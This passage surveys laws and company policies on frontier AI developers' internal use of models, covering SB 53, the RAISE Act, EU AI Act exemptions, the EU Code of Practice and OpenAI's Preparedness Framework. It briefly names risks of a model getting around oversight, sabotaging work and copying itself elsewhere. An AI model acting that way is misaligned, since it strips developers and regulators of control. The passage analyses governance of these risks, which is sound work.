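California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, explicitly covers internal use. Frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review whether their safeguards are adequate before they use a model extensively inside the company, and must report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an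 imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical text and takes effect at the start of 2027. Delaney and colleagues point out a large weakness in both laws, which is that companies have to follow the plan they describe, but the plan doesn't have to meet any minimum standard. Both laws apply only to developers of frontier models, so they don't cover the bank's workshop.

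It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats the question as open and examines the articles on both sides. The Act applies to providers who put an AI system into service, to organisations in the EU that use one, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. These provisions could bring an internal model within the Act. However, Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. An AI company could try to fit automated AI research under either exemption.

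The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further than the Act's own text, but it binds only the companies that sign it. They must protect against their models sabotaging work or copying themselves elsewhere, and must tell the European AI Office how they use a model, including for developing other models. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 legal texts in the United States and the EU and found that in most of them "deploy" could plausibly mean more than public or commercial release.

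Companies' own rules can cover stages before deployment if the companies apply them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. Under the April 2025 version, a model at the High level needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needed them during development. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company confirmed this two weeks later. The requirements for the Critical level therefore covered a model's own development, which confinement does not restrict. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model and decided which safeguards were good enough.

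OpenAI has since proposed stricter practice for the whole industry. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Around the start of December, its leaders suggested common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross one. The leaders would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes such scores are hard to compare between companies. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.
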